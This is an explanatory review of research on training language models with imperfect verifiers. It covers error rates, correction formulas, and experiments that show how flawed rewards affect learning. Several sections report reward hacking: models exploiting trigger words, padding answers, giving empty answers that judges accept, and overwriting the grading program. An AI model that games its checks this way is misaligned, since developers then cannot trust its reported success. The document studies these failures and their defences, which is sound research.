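To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They flipped correct verdicts at random, at different rates for good and bad programs, and used no KL penalty. The table shows the share of held-out problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on its first attempt after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs.

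| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

When J was just below zero, making the verifier slightly worse than a coin toss, training destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, probably because of their effect on σ. The model failed most problems at first, so a high false-positive rate made the observed rewards vary widely, which raised σ and weakened the signal. On easy tasks, false negatives should weaken the signal more than false positives do.

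The experiment gives less support to the claim about the eventual outcome of training, because the noisy runs had not caught up with the clean one when training ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a more direct test on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were trained with more rollouts per prompt to make up for random errors, but an accuracy gap persisted even with much more compute. Developers with a fixed budget should therefore expect random errors to reduce accuracy somewhat, even if longer training would eventually close the gap.

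Ordinary graders seem to have average error rates well above zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. The table shows error rates from that paper, as reported in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, along with rates from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025).

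| Grader and task | False positives | False negatives | J | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Cai and colleagues |
| Language model as verifier, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | Cai and colleagues |
| AceMath-7B reward model, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model, mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
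| Mistral-7B reward model, code | 53% | 23.1% | 0.24 | El Mansouri and colleagues |

These are averages over many tasks, so J can be positive overall but negative for some kinds of task. A developer who looks only at the average will miss this.

### Correcting the scores

A developer who knows both error rates, for instance from an audit against a trusted check, can run the formula backwards. The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

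r̂ = (r − ρ⁺) / J

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, the correction changes an observed 1 to 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and an observed 0 to −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A good output passes 80% of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A bad output passes 10% of the time, so its corrected score averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. These averages equal the true rewards, although the individual corrected scores do not.

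The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. For a good output, the variance of the corrected score is ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)/J², which is 0.33 in the example. If the error rates rise to 0.4 and 0.5, J falls to 0.1, the corrected scores become 6 and −4, and the variance rises to 25. Estimating the average equally well would then take about 77 times as many records, because the correction cannot restore information lost to the errors.

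GRPO's usual normalisation also cancels the correction. If the observed rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the corrected rewards are 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 and −0.14. The correction multiplies both the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation by 1/0.7, so dividing one by the other gives the same advantages as the uncorrected rewards, +1.73 and −0.58. The correction therefore has to come after the normalisation or change the divisor.

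El Mansouri and colleagues tried two ways around this. One is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as the Dr. GRPO algorithm does. The other is to divide by an estimate of how much the true rewards vary, which they get by subtracting the variance the errors added from the variance of the corrected scores. They tested the second approach on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B, using a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%. Accuracy was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with the backward correction alone, 77.9% with both the correction and the new divisor, and 78.4% with clean rewards. The first two figures are practically the same, as the algebra predicts.

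They ran more tests with Dr. GRPO. The table shows final accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model and false-positive / false-negative rates | J | Uncorrected | Corrected | Clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 59.8% | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 35.0% | 38.5% | 65.7% |

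The correction helped in every row, though at J = 0.1 it recovered less than a third of the loss. In one row the corrected Llama model did better than the model trained on clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest the correction may act as regularisation. Chance differences between runs are another possible explanation, since the correction can at best restore the clean signal on average.

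These experiments used the same pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, 1/J. This amounts to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. It is a valid fix when errors have made the reward too weak relative to the penalty, but a developer could get the same effect by tuning those two settings. Gupta and Joshi add that the experiments left out ratio clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. A short test with clipping raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points, so the training setup may have caused part of the damage.

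The correction is more useful when J differs between sources of feedback. If automated tests have a J of 0.9 and users' replies have a J of 0.3, dividing each score by its own J puts the scores on the same scale, but it also gives the largest scores to the noisiest records.

El Mansouri and colleagues also trained on real reward models, whose errors need not be random. Correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics and by 0.1 to 1.5 points in code. But J did not reliably show which reward model was better. AceMath had the higher J of the two mathematics reward models, yet both language models learned less from it, with or without correction. The researchers measured the error rates on a set in which they had artificially corrupted half of the answers, and a reward model may make different errors when it grades a language model's own mistakes.

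### When one error rate is unknown

False positives are often harder to measure than false negatives, because somebody has to find the error in an output that passed. Cai and colleagues therefore also propose a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It scores an accepted output ρ⁻ and a rejected one −(1 − ρ⁻). With the same error rates as before, these scores are 0.2 and −0.8. Good outputs then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and bad ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. The difference is J, so the updates point in the right direction on average, and the learning rate can make up for their smaller size.

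These scores equal the observed reward minus a constant, 1 − ρ⁻. The constant centres the scores so that, on average, training doesn't change how likely good outputs are and makes bad ones less likely. Subtracting a group mean afterwards would remove the constant, so this correction is most useful when there is no group, as in live use.

Errors can slow a model's learning of the skill being trained and also harm its general abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Cai and colleagues, mathematics training with uncorrected errors lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

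### Noisy preferences between two outputs

Some feedback consists of choices, as when a programmer sees two versions of a function and keeps one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss for preferring output a to output b is

ℓ(a, b) = −log sigmoid(β · [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of a relative to b, compared with the starting model.

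Suppose that people choose the worse output with probability ε, whatever the pair. Robust DPO applies the backward correction to the loss:

ℓ_robust(a, b) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(a, b) − ε · ℓ(b, a)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here 1 − 2ε replaces J. If one in five recorded choices is wrong, the loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded choice minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite choice. Averaged over right and wrong recorded choices, this equals the loss for the right choice.

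This loss has similar drawbacks. Its divisor approaches zero as ε approaches one half, which makes the loss very sensitive to single records. The subtracted term leaves the loss with no lower limit, so training can always reduce it by strengthening the policy's preference for the output labelled as better. Developers therefore need to limit how long they train on each pair. The formula also assumes that ε is the same for every pair, which is doubtful because people make more mistakes when two outputs are close in quality.

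### One output or the whole group

Two verifiers can have the same error rates and still affect training differently, depending on whether their errors occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on basic Python problems, with 374 for training and 90 for evaluation. Each problem had three unit tests. The policy wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed.

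In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, the researchers made a new random draw that had a fixed probability of flipping every test result for all 16 programs at once. The table shows Qwen3 8B's score on the uncorrupted tests, averaged over two evaluations late in training. Before training, it scored 48.7%.

| Chance of a flip | J | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
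|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 89.0% | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 88.4% | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 87.0% | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 80.6% | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 35.5% | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Flip rates of up to 20% did little visible harm, although the intervals are consistent with losses of nearly 3 points. The intervals reflect variation among the three to six training runs in each row, but not the effect of choosing other problems. At 50%, the runs ended so differently that the last interval is too wide to be informative. The flips did not affect the penalty for answers without a proper code block, so some of the improvement under heavy noise may come from learning to finish an answer in the right format.

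Plesner and colleagues then kept the flip rate at 10% and changed which results flipped together.

| What each flip affects | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| All tests for all 16 programs | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| One test for all 16 programs | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| All tests for one program | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| One test for one program | 85.2% | 86.4% |

Both models did worse when the flips affected single programs than when they affected the whole group. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

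A possible explanation is the way GRPO calculates advantages. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage but leaves the advantages' sizes and the rewards' standard deviation unchanged. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times what it would be without errors. When the model trains on the same problem again, it usually undoes a reversed update.

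Flipping a single program's score creates a false difference within its group. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. If every score is flipped, all the programs get 0, every advantage is 0, and the group has no effect on training. If only one score is flipped, that program gets an advantage of −3.87, and training pushes hard against a correct solution. At a flip rate of 10%, at least one of the 16 programs gets a wrong score 81% of the time. These errors hit correct programs at random, so they cancel out in the long run, but until then they add a lot of variation.

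Single flips also weaken the remaining signal. Suppose 15 of the 16 programs are correct. Independent flips at a 10% rate raise the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail rewards from about 0.24 to 0.36, and dividing by the larger number shrinks the difference between good and bad programs. By the formula J/σ, the signal keeps about 54% of its clean strength, compared with 80% when whole groups flip. The problem worsens as the policy improves, because more groups become nearly unanimous. Plesner and colleagues caution that this algebra alone does not prove which kind of error is better for the final model.

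A live agent usually faces the less favourable case. A broken test server may reverse the verdicts on many attempts at one task, but a user's mistaken reaction affects a single output.

### Wrong answers that the model already favours

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, also report a high tolerance for errors. They flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions in a mathematics training set, so that wrong answers to those questions earned the reward and correct ones did not. They used PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO that trains a second model to estimate advantages. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% for clean rewards. When the rewards were flipped for half of the questions, the model learned nothing, which fits J = 0. But Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B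 collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J is then 0.4 and the theory predicts slow progress at worst.

Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a verifier whose reference answers were wrong answers the model had produced. To get these answers, they started with an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16.4% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some answers differed from the reference only in form. Removing the correct answers left 12,769 problems with wrong references.

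A model trained only on wrong reference answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, with similar gaps on problems from two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Its average reward was 149% higher than that of the model trained on correct answers, because its own familiar mistakes were easier for it to reproduce than correct solutions. When given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than it had before training.

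The errors in this experiment were not random in the way the formula requires, because the wrong reference for a problem stayed the same every time the problem came up and matched an answer the model already tended to give. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time, so bad updates tended to cancel out. Lv and colleagues rewarded all wrong answers alike on a flipped question, so the model had no particular mistake to converge on.

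A coding agent can run into the same problem. Suppose a test still contains the old, faulty reading of a date, so that every correct repair fails and a patch that keeps the fault passes. On this task ρ⁻ is 1, and J equals minus the share of bad patches that pass. Each attempt reinforces the fault, even if J is close to 1 over the whole test suite.

This also explains why correction did not help. Zhu and Kang mixed wrong and correct references in equal shares and set the forward correction's error rate to the actual share of wrong ones. The correction did no better than plain GRPO, nor did four other algorithms meant to stabilise training. All five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean data. A correction based on one error rate treats all problems alike, but some problems had perfect references and others had a J of zero or less. No single factor can reverse the updates on problems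 with bad references without also reversing them on those with good ones. The GRPO normalisation Zhu and Kang used may have weakened the correction further.

Zhu and Kang found a similar pattern with human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. The forward correction again brought no consistent improvement. Although people made these errors, not models, the errors also stayed the same throughout training. An ambiguous question can also mislead a model just as it misled the annotator.

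The two sides' results differ less than their titles suggest. Lv and colleagues lost about 4 points when the reward was flipped on 40% of questions. Zhu and Kang lost 1.5 points when 10% of references were wrong, and their largest losses in mathematics came when nearly every reference was wrong. An imperfect verifier can be good enough if its errors are random and J is well above zero. When errors recur on the same tasks and reward mistakes the model already makes, more training reinforces those mistakes, and the references need to be fixed.

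A wrong reference should do less harm if the model never matches it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label can influence training only if some of the policy's outputs match it. If every output fails, all advantages are zero. Yet when Zhu and Kang replaced the references with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is that a single chance match in a group of 16 outputs gets an advantage of +3.87. Because no correct references remained to reward sound reasoning, the model could learn only from these chance matches.

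### Can random rewards teach anything?

If rewards are pure chance, J is zero and the average update should be too. Yet Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics when trained with random or incorrect rewards. Models trained on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong scored within 5 points of those trained on correct answers on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang later used a cleaned version of the same dataset and traced part of this effect to correct answers mixed in with the wrong ones.

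Some of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had. Shao and colleagues suggested that training brings out reasoning habits learned in pretraining. Lv and colleagues got Qwen2.5-7B above 70% by rewarding only phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking any answers. Clipping can also let random rewards move the policy, because it limits updates unevenly. Qwen2.5-7B can complete at least some MATH-500 problems word for word from their opening lines, which suggests that they were in its pretraining data and makes its gains on that benchmark hard to interpret.

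Nobody has fully separated these explanations, so a rising benchmark score does not prove to a developer that the feedback is informative. A comparison run that rewards only the format of the answer shows how much of the improvement needed no information about correctness.

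## Errors the agent can learn to exploit

Systematic false positives are more dangerous than random errors because training can reinforce whatever behaviour triggers them.

### What corrupted rewards can reveal

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this problem a formal model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities of moving between states, a true reward r*(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s, and a corruption function C. The agent sees only

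r(s) = C_s(r*(s))

In "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", a corruption function C turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In most states C changes nothing. In one of the paper's examples, though, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads 1 whatever the true reward is. The equivalent for a coding agent might be a neglected file where almost any patch survives.

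If the corruption function C can be any function, no agent can reliably do well. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world, where the true reward of every state is 1 − r*(s) and the corruption function cancels the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t over t steps, so a higher total in one means an equally lower total in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for that world, is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

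The problem remains even when corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues assumed that a limited number of states were corrupt, that good states were plentiful and that the agent could stay in any state. In the worst case, an agent that maximises observed reward still has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt and 1 is the highest possible reward. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one does equally badly, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt. In a simulation, a small grid had four squares worth 0.9 and one corrupt square that displayed 1 but was worth 0. A standard learning algorithm got an average observed reward of 0.924 and an average true reward of 0.009.

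An agent has difficulty learning the true rewards when it can observe each state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues show that decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward from other states, can help. Suppose a coding agent gets 0 for a patch in a well-tested file and 1 for a patch in a neglected one, and at most one of these scores is wrong. Both patches may be bad, both may be good, or the scores may be right. But if two reviewers each score both patches, agree on 0 and 1, and at most one reviewer is unreliable, the scores must be right. In general, the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each one from a state that is certainly safe, or from more than 2q states of which at most q are corrupt, so that sound observations always form a majority.

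For a live agent, a trusted check can serve as the safe state. More ratings from the same kind of user may not help, since users who never open the neglected file all miss the same fault. The theorem also assumes a fixed corruption function and a known limit on the number of corrupt states, and a live system has neither. When richer data are unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest limiting optimisation by choosing at random among high-scoring options.

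*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) studies a milder case, in which an adversary corrupts a share ε of noisy reward observations. Even then, an error of order √ε can remain, because two environments whose true values differ by that much can produce indistinguishable rewards.

### How accepted errors spread

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models trained with a verifier. It assumes that the verifier never changes and accepts every correct output but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of outputs the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Training increases p, which is the average reward. The share of correct outputs is p(1 − q), so it can fall while p rises. For example, if p rises from 50% to 80% and q rises from 10% to 50%, the share of correct outputs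 falls from 45% to 40%.

Whether q grows depends on how the three kinds of output are related inside the model. Write G for correct outputs, H for wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and N for rejected ones. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the weights would move to make each kind more likely. The log odds z = log(q/(1 − q)) then change at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) · [(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖²]

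The first term in the brackets is positive if learning to give correct outputs instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. It can be negative, and if it is negative enough, accepted errors decline despite the flawed verifier. The second term is never negative and, other things equal, increases with q, so accepted errors can promote their own growth.

The training record cannot show which of these is happening, because the verifier would issue the same verdicts whether every accepted output was correct or some were wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can reliably detect accepted errors, and that no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer such errors without sacrificing correct outputs. These are worst-case results. A developer who sees thousands of empty answers with full marks will know that something is wrong, but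 only because they know from outside the record what a correct answer looks like.

### Planting errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with deliberately faulty verifiers. The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could track the true reward throughout. They set the difficulty so that each model started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems, with four attempts at each.

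They compared random errors with several systematic ones. Some verifiers rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format, or in English. Others accepted answers that were merely close to the right one, or accepted any output that contained a chosen word. Training had one of four outcomes:

- **Ideal:** the verifier makes practically no errors, and the true reward rises as it should.
- **Delay:** the true reward rises more slowly but ends up at a similar level.
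- **Plateau:** the true reward improves, then stalls well below the ideal level.
- **Collapse:** the true reward eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table shows the share of single attempts that solved a new problem after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
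| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. The models could learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to confuse the program that identified the language. A model cannot avoid the rejections if the verifier rejects everything on a particular subject, and Egashira and colleagues note that learning on that subject can then at best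 plateau.

Systematic false positives did much more harm. When near misses counted as correct, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. Accuracy did not collapse, because getting close to the right answer still requires doing most of the arithmetic correctly.

### Why one word was fatal and another was not

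The models changed how they answered depending on which word was rewarded, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. With "Certainly", they opened with the word and then gave an otherwise normal solution, which was usually correct. When the word was "python", they wrote something like a computer program, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

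C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the outputs y in S_t

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. C(t) is positive when outputs with the trigger are better than average for their prompts and negative when they are worse.

A hypothetical group of four outputs shows how a harmful trigger takes over. One output is correct, two are wrong, and the fourth is wrong but contains the trigger. A perfect verifier gives the fourth output an advantage of −0.58. The faulty verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the triggered output gets an advantage of +1 while the other three average −0.33. Training moves the policy towards the trigger and away from ordinary reasoning, including the reasoning that sometimes gave correct answers. Once every output contains the trigger, all the advantages are zero, so the verifier's rewards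 no longer change the policy. The word "Certainly" can take over in the same way, but the model keeps the arithmetic it has already learned.

The trigger's initial frequency also matters, because training can reinforce only what the policy already does sometimes. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases, each found in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. Four of the runs show the pattern.

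| Share of outputs containing the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The two harmful phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but only the more frequent one caused a collapse. The rarer one disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly without it. The two helpful phrases spread along with correct reasoning, whatever their initial frequency, and led to plateaus. The experiment covers only a narrow range of frequencies, with one run per phrase, so it does not show whether a model trained for longer would find a trigger that initially appears in one output in 10,000.

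A trigger also has to work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" triggered the false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the models stopped exploiting it. The larger OLMo3-32B showed the same overall pattern as the smaller models.

The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The initial false-positive rate fell, but final accuracy was also lower, probably because the verifier now rewarded consistent over- or underestimation. J can also be high when training begins and fall sharply once the policy finds a trigger.

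The same flaw can affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that verifier worked as well as a perfect one. But near misses, which only stalled the base models, made this model collapse at all but the tightest tolerance. A developer who tests a verifier on one model's outputs cannot assume it is safe for another model.

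### Can a developer predict the damage?

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues are more hopeful about prediction in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation names the factors that decided the case, such as the user's role, and no others. Each policy has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a program can work out exactly which factors mattered.

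Before training, the researchers gave each flawed verifier pairs of explanations and measured how often it preferred the worse one. They call this rate the selection error and count a tie as half an error. The true reward was 0.731 before reinforcement learning.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the right factors | 0 | 0.871 |
| The right factors, but confusing some related ones | 0.030 | 0.844 |
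| Naming the factors that mattered, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Any list of factors sufficient to settle the case | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The model exploited the sufficiency check by padding its lists. In one late explanation, it named eight factors when only three mattered. By the end of training, the observed reward was 0.940. The decision-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less harm, because nearly every output stated the right decision and earned full reward, so 137 of 150 steps had no difference in reward to learn from.

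Arunkumar and colleagues therefore combine three measurements: the selection error, whether the verifier scores outputs too high or too low on average, and how often all the rewards in a short trial run are the same. Together these predicted the kind of failure that would follow, but not its size. The sufficiency check did some harm in all ten repeat runs, clearly so in seven, but the amount varied. The method also needs example outputs that include the exploit. These are easy to get when the exploit is padding, but much harder when nobody has thought of the exploit yet.

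### Where real verifiers err

Real verifiers both reject good answers and accept bad ones, but usually make one mistake more often than the other. The review by Gupta and Joshi finds that the more common mistake depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. Rules that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting good answers, while test suites and judges often accept bad ones.

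| Verifier | Usual fault | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for mathematics answers | Reject correct answers | 7–14% of correct answers |
| Rules for general science answers | Reject correct answers | 42–65% of correct answers |
| Tests for repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | Accept a wrong patch found by a deliberate search | 28.5% of sampled tasks |
| Software tests written by language models | Are defective and reject a correct patch | 61.9% of the time |
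| Weak judge, medical criteria | Accepts unmet criteria | 10.3%, with 6.8% false negatives |
| Weak judge, science criteria | Accepts unmet criteria | 19.8%, with 4.4% false negatives |

These percentages measure different things. The SWE-bench figure counts tasks whose tests would accept some wrong patch, though an ordinary agent might never write that patch. The figures for answer rules count errors on normal outputs, and some of those errors come from configuration alone. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of which were equivalent to the reference.

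Judges can accept responses that contain no answer. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of such responses on average and Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8%, while GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. These models all date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current judges. The review warns that larger judges are not reliably safer and that using several may help less than expected. In one study, nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

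Nearly all of these rates come from fixed sets of outputs, but an agent's outputs keep changing during training. In one experiment outside training, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A verifier that passes an audit may therefore miss far more wrong answers later in training, because the agent's mistakes have become more convincing.

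### What training does with real errors

Natural errors can be as destructive as planted ones when a shortcut works on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a vulnerable judge in which 94.26% of outputs became the same empty phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers. In a coding experiment, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded it. It did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

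Models can also pick up such habits from training examples. In one experiment, six models first trained on examples of which only 1.2% contained cheating. Two of them were cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

But a verifier can accept many wrong outputs without much effect on the agent. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared two test suites for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The original suite has about three tests per problem, and the stricter one has about 105. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, one with each suite, and repeated the comparison five times. Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the results.

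Training with the original suite produced an observed reward 8.37 points higher. On new problems scored with the stricter tests, that model did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 worse. The leak inflated the training figures, but any loss of ability was too small to detect.

Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests. Only 47.57% were wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty extra test had rejected, programs that were given invalid test inputs, and programs that ran out of time. Treating every disagreement between the suites as a false positive would have roughly doubled the count.

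The weak tests did little damage, and Zhang concludes that they selected existing errors rather than teaching the model to exploit them. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives hardly changed during training, and the untrained model already made the same characteristic mistakes. The damage was probably also limited because a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem usually earns nothing on the next, whereas "python" earned a reward on every sum. Correct programs also continued to pass, so on most problems the tests still favoured good code. By contrast, in Zhu and Kang's experiments, where wrong references did lasting harm, the verifier rejected the right answer and rewarded a mistake instead.

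The result is reassuring only for small models and short problems. False positives also did not increase in 800-step runs with two other models, but only one of those experiments was sensitive enough to be convincing. An agent working in a large codebase has more opportunities to find one shortcut that works everywhere, such as changing how the tests run.

### Defences during training

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives in reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None of the defences they reviewed has worked against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

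The most direct defence is to use a trusted check for some training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for one step in ten, the plateaus mostly turned into delays. To prevent a collapse, they needed one every second step, which would be too expensive for most real tasks. The models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so it no longer influenced training, and all the useful learning came from the trusted steps. Keeping the trigger is acceptable if it is a harmless word, but not if it is a harmful habit, such as leaving a security hole.

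Moya and colleagues apply trusted checks to some of the accepted outputs instead of to whole training steps. They then correct each update to make the errors found by these checks less likely and correct outputs more likely. In a test with a language model, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the correction reversed the decline. The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the verifier's tendency to reinforce errors. The guarantee applies only to the current policy, so the checks have to continue as the policy changes.

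Developers can also retrain a judge on the responses it wrongly accepted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, this reduced the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. A new search still found responses that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policy performs a similar search as it trains, so a developer would probably have to repeat the retraining.

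A structural check closes a particular loophole by testing something the original verifier did not. In one logic task, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the verifier checked only the labels. Some models listed the answers instead of inferring a rule. Retesting each solution on an equivalent version of the problem kept the observed and true rewards close. Such checks are precise, but each must be designed for its task and does not address other errors.

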